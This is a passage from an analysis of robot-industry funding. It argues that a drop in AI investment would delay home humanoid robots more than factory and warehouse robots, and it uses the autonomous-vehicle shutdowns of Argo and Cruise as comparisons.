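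Humanoid makers are more vulnerable because most have no parent company like Alphabet, and a fall in enthusiasm for AI would hit their investors, their data-collection customers and their share prices together. How much this matters depends on how quickly their robots become reliable. If their robots improve as fast as Xiaomi's factory robot did, a company with three years of funding could make a lot of progress on a single factory job. If home robots improve as slowly as Tesla's cars did, the same funding would add only one or two nines of reliability.

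So a contraction in funding would probably delay home robots much more than factory and warehouse robots. Companies with a narrow product could keep improving it with revenue from customers, as Ambi has, while collecting data. Those that depend on a humanoid working in any home would need a narrower job for it, a rich buyer or very patient investors.

A sharp fall in funding wouldn't undo the progress already made. After Argo and Cruise closed, Ford and GM put many of those companies' engineers to work on driver assistance. Cheap motors, trained models and recordings would likewise outlast the humanoid companies that paid for them, provided someone bought or published them. But with less funding, companies would buy new data more slowly. Closing Goldberg's gap would cost at least $13 billion at current prices, and few robot makers could pay even a small part of that from what they earn today.
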